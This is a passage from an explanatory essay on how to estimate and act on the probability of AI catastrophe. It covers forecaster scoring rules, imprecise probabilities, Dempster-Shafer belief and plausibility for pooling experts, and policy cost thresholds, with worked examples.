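Forecasters with no theory can cite their past successes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. G could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet the two would have almost identical scores. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G, each would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

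Those figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the luck mostly cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. Only the 1,000 or so questions to which G answers 1% matter. G expects about ten of those events to happen, but only about five do. An organiser who asked mainly about rare events could therefore detect the exaggeration with around 1,000 questions, which is a lot for a person but easy for an AI forecaster.

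Harford describes one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses will sometimes happen, so organisers can score those forecasts. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Even if the forecasts of small disasters proved accurate, someone would still have to extrapolate from them to a much larger disaster, as with the terrorism data.

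Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because worried people gather in certain fields and partly because of how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to avoid very low answers. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report their average, about 5%. But 5% is also the right figure for that forecaster to act on, so the scoring rule does not distort the decision.

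A better reason for suspicion is that people who know little about an event may mistakenly think humility requires them to avoid very low probabilities. In an example from titotal, Ed knows little about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000.

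There are also reasons people might underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave them aside. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This political principle gives no reason to think the risk is small.

### Policy without a probability

Billions of lives are at stake, so even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe, because the reward would be infinite. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and advise governments to reject them and adopt policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

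Aryeh Englander replied on AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. He identified the weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They promise a separate argument that restrictions would backfire, but that argument would have to explain how AI disasters come about, and they have just said that no reliable theory does.

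Another commenter asks what would happen if a large share of national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons next year at 5%. No sensible government would ignore them just because the figure did not come from a frequency.

Some defenders of probability argue that people who act under uncertainty are already using one. Suppose a $1 billion programme would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A government that turns the programme down acts as if the probability of the disaster were below 0.1%, whether or not any official has thought of a number. This is a strong argument against pretending to have no view. But the refusal implies only an upper limit on the probability, and the officials may have doubted that the programme would work.

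Masrani argues in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that people need not choose by weighing outcomes by their probabilities. They can instead propose several actions, criticise each one, and take whichever best survives, spending more time on more important decisions. This describes many good decisions fairly well. However, one of the first criticisms of any costly precaution will be that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and anyone answering this must discuss how likely the danger is.

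Harford worries instead that forecasters may accurately estimate the wrong thing. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could not tell from an accurate p(doom) whether to prepare for a rogue AI or a terrorist's pathogen.

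### A range instead of a number

People who find one number too precise could give a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a common version of this idea, which represents one person's beliefs as a set of exact probabilities and updates each one on new evidence by Bayes' rule. If the probabilities range from 1% to 20%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe moves the range to about 3% to 43%.

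A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows why someone might give a range instead of a single probability. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is one third. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the chance of blue or yellow is two thirds. No single probability for blue fits both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. A range from 0 to two thirds describes what they know about blue.

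The difficulty with giving a range is deciding how to act on it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for a claim H runs from 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | gain $5 | gain $5 |

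Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Her range extends well beyond both limits, so it seems reasonable for her to decline either bet on its own. But if she declines both, she gives up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that. She could avoid it by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range, and would then accept both bets. But if her evidence is too vague to justify believing that the probability is exactly 45%, it is odd that it should justify betting as if it were.

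A government that puts the probability of AI catastrophe between 1% and 20% could make the same mistake. It might reject one programme because the risk could be high and another because the risk could be low, even though adopting both would be better than adopting neither, whatever the risk.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected result is best. Someone who applies this rule to each bet separately rejects both, because Bet A loses $5 on average if the probability is 80%, and Bet B loses $7.50 if it is 10%. Someone who applies it to the whole series accepts both, because the pair gains $5 at every probability. Planning ahead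 therefore solves the problem in this case, but it is easier for one person facing two bets than for a government whose departments decide years apart.

### Belief and Plausibility

A probability of 25% could come from a thorough study or from near-total ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report separately how much evidence they have for a catastrophe and how much against it. The method comes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory.

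He explains it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The evidence guarantees a chance of only 1/6, called the Belief in a star, because you know of just one star among the six sides. The chance could be as high as 4/6, called the Plausibility, because only two sides certainly have no star. The gap between the two values exists because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

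For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates probability as

p = C/(C + N)

| View [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

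Two experts could both answer "25%" in a survey, one because she knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, the other because he has almost no evidence and can rule out hardly anything. An official should want to know which kind of expert gave the answer, because more research could completely change the second expert's estimate.

Lohn applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups that gave 0.1% and 25% in the adversarial collaboration. The two groups could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe if the sceptics' view were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doubts that this is what happened, since the concerned group had its own arguments for catastrophe and the sceptics had theirs against it.

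The formula for probability can mislead because it ignores I, the expert's ignorance. An expert with a trace of evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100%. Another convention splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would put the second expert in the table at about 50% instead of 25%. So analysts cannot reliably convert between the three numbers and a probability without asking the expert what she meant.

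### Combining two experts

How an analyst treats ignorance matters even more when combining several experts' opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each has independent evidence. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% stand for.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 stand for ignorance, the experts' views, written as [Belief, Disbelief, Ignorance], are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 minus the part where both are ignorant, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32.

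If the remainders stand for certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one view by each part of the other:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.29 and divides what remains by 1 − 0.29, which raises Belief from 0.03 to 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. As a compromise, Lohn also treats each expert as only 30% reliable, counting 70% of each view as ignorance.

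| What the remainder stands for | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief in catastrophe therefore ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, although the two experts' stated figures are the same in every row. An ordinary survey does not collect the information needed to tell which row is right.

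The 0.042 also depends on the probability the experts started from. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 0.042 if they started at 0.5, and 0.28 if they started at 0.1.

Lohn acknowledges that no rule is best in every case and that the rules can produce strange results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the last 1% to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead.

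He also concedes that the three numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice giving, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than whether she is right. His main aim is clearer communication, which he thinks only requires officials to ask two questions besides the usual one: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not?

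These are good questions, and they fit with Alexander's view that a probability is not meant to measure how much someone knows. He says a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports that figure can ask. The Plausibility figure itself is less useful because it is close to 100% for almost anything about which there is little evidence, including Narayanan and Kapoor's alien landing, and an official cannot prepare for everything that nobody has ruled out.

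### When the exact number matters

For many decisions, it is enough to know whether the probability is above or below some threshold. If a measure would remove a share f of the risk and the catastrophe would be a loss of L, the measure is worth its cost when

p > cost/(f × L)

Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of world output. Suppose also that a testing programme would cost $10 billion and remove 1% of the risk, while a long worldwide delay in building advanced AI would cost $50 trillion and remove half of it.

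| | Testing programme | Worldwide delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $50 trillion |
| Threshold probability | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 2% | $200 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 20% | $2 trillion | $100 trillion |

The testing programme is worth its cost whether the probability is 2% or 20%, so officials who disagree about the number can still agree to fund it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that even a 1% chance of developing a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautions. The delay, however, is worthwhile at 20% but not at 2%, so that decision depends heavily on the probability.

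A reader commenting on Hanania's article thought that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. That is true of cheap precautions, but it is true of expensive ones only if the loss is large enough. Someone who also counts future generations might put the loss at $10,000 trillion, which would lower the probability needed to justify the delay to 1%, below both figures. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about Pascal's wager, in which a large enough loss means that any probability justifies any cost.

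The share of risk that a measure removes, f, matters just as much. If the delay removed only a fifth of the risk, the threshold would be 25%, and someone whose p(doom) is 20% should reject it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, f is negative and no p(doom) could justify the delay on these grounds. Two governments that agree on p(doom) but not on f could therefore reach opposite decisions, and a better estimate of p(doom) would not settle their disagreement.

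The same calculation shows when a range is good enough. A range of 1% to 20% lies entirely above the 0.1% threshold for the testing programme, so a government doesn't need to choose a figure within it to decide on the programme. The 10% threshold for the delay falls inside the range, so the government has to narrow the range, choose a figure or decide on other grounds.

Narrowing it could be very valuable. If further research is equally likely to leave the government's estimate at 2% or at 20%, its estimate today should be 11%, and the delay has an expected net benefit of $5 trillion. If the government does the research first, it will order the delay only if the estimate turns out to be 20%, in which case the net benefit is $50 trillion. The expected net benefit is then $25 trillion, which is $20 trillion more than from ordering the delay now, so the research is worth up to $20 trillion,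 provided that it is finished while a delay is still possible. The research is worth nothing for the decision about the testing programme, because the government should go ahead with the programme either way.
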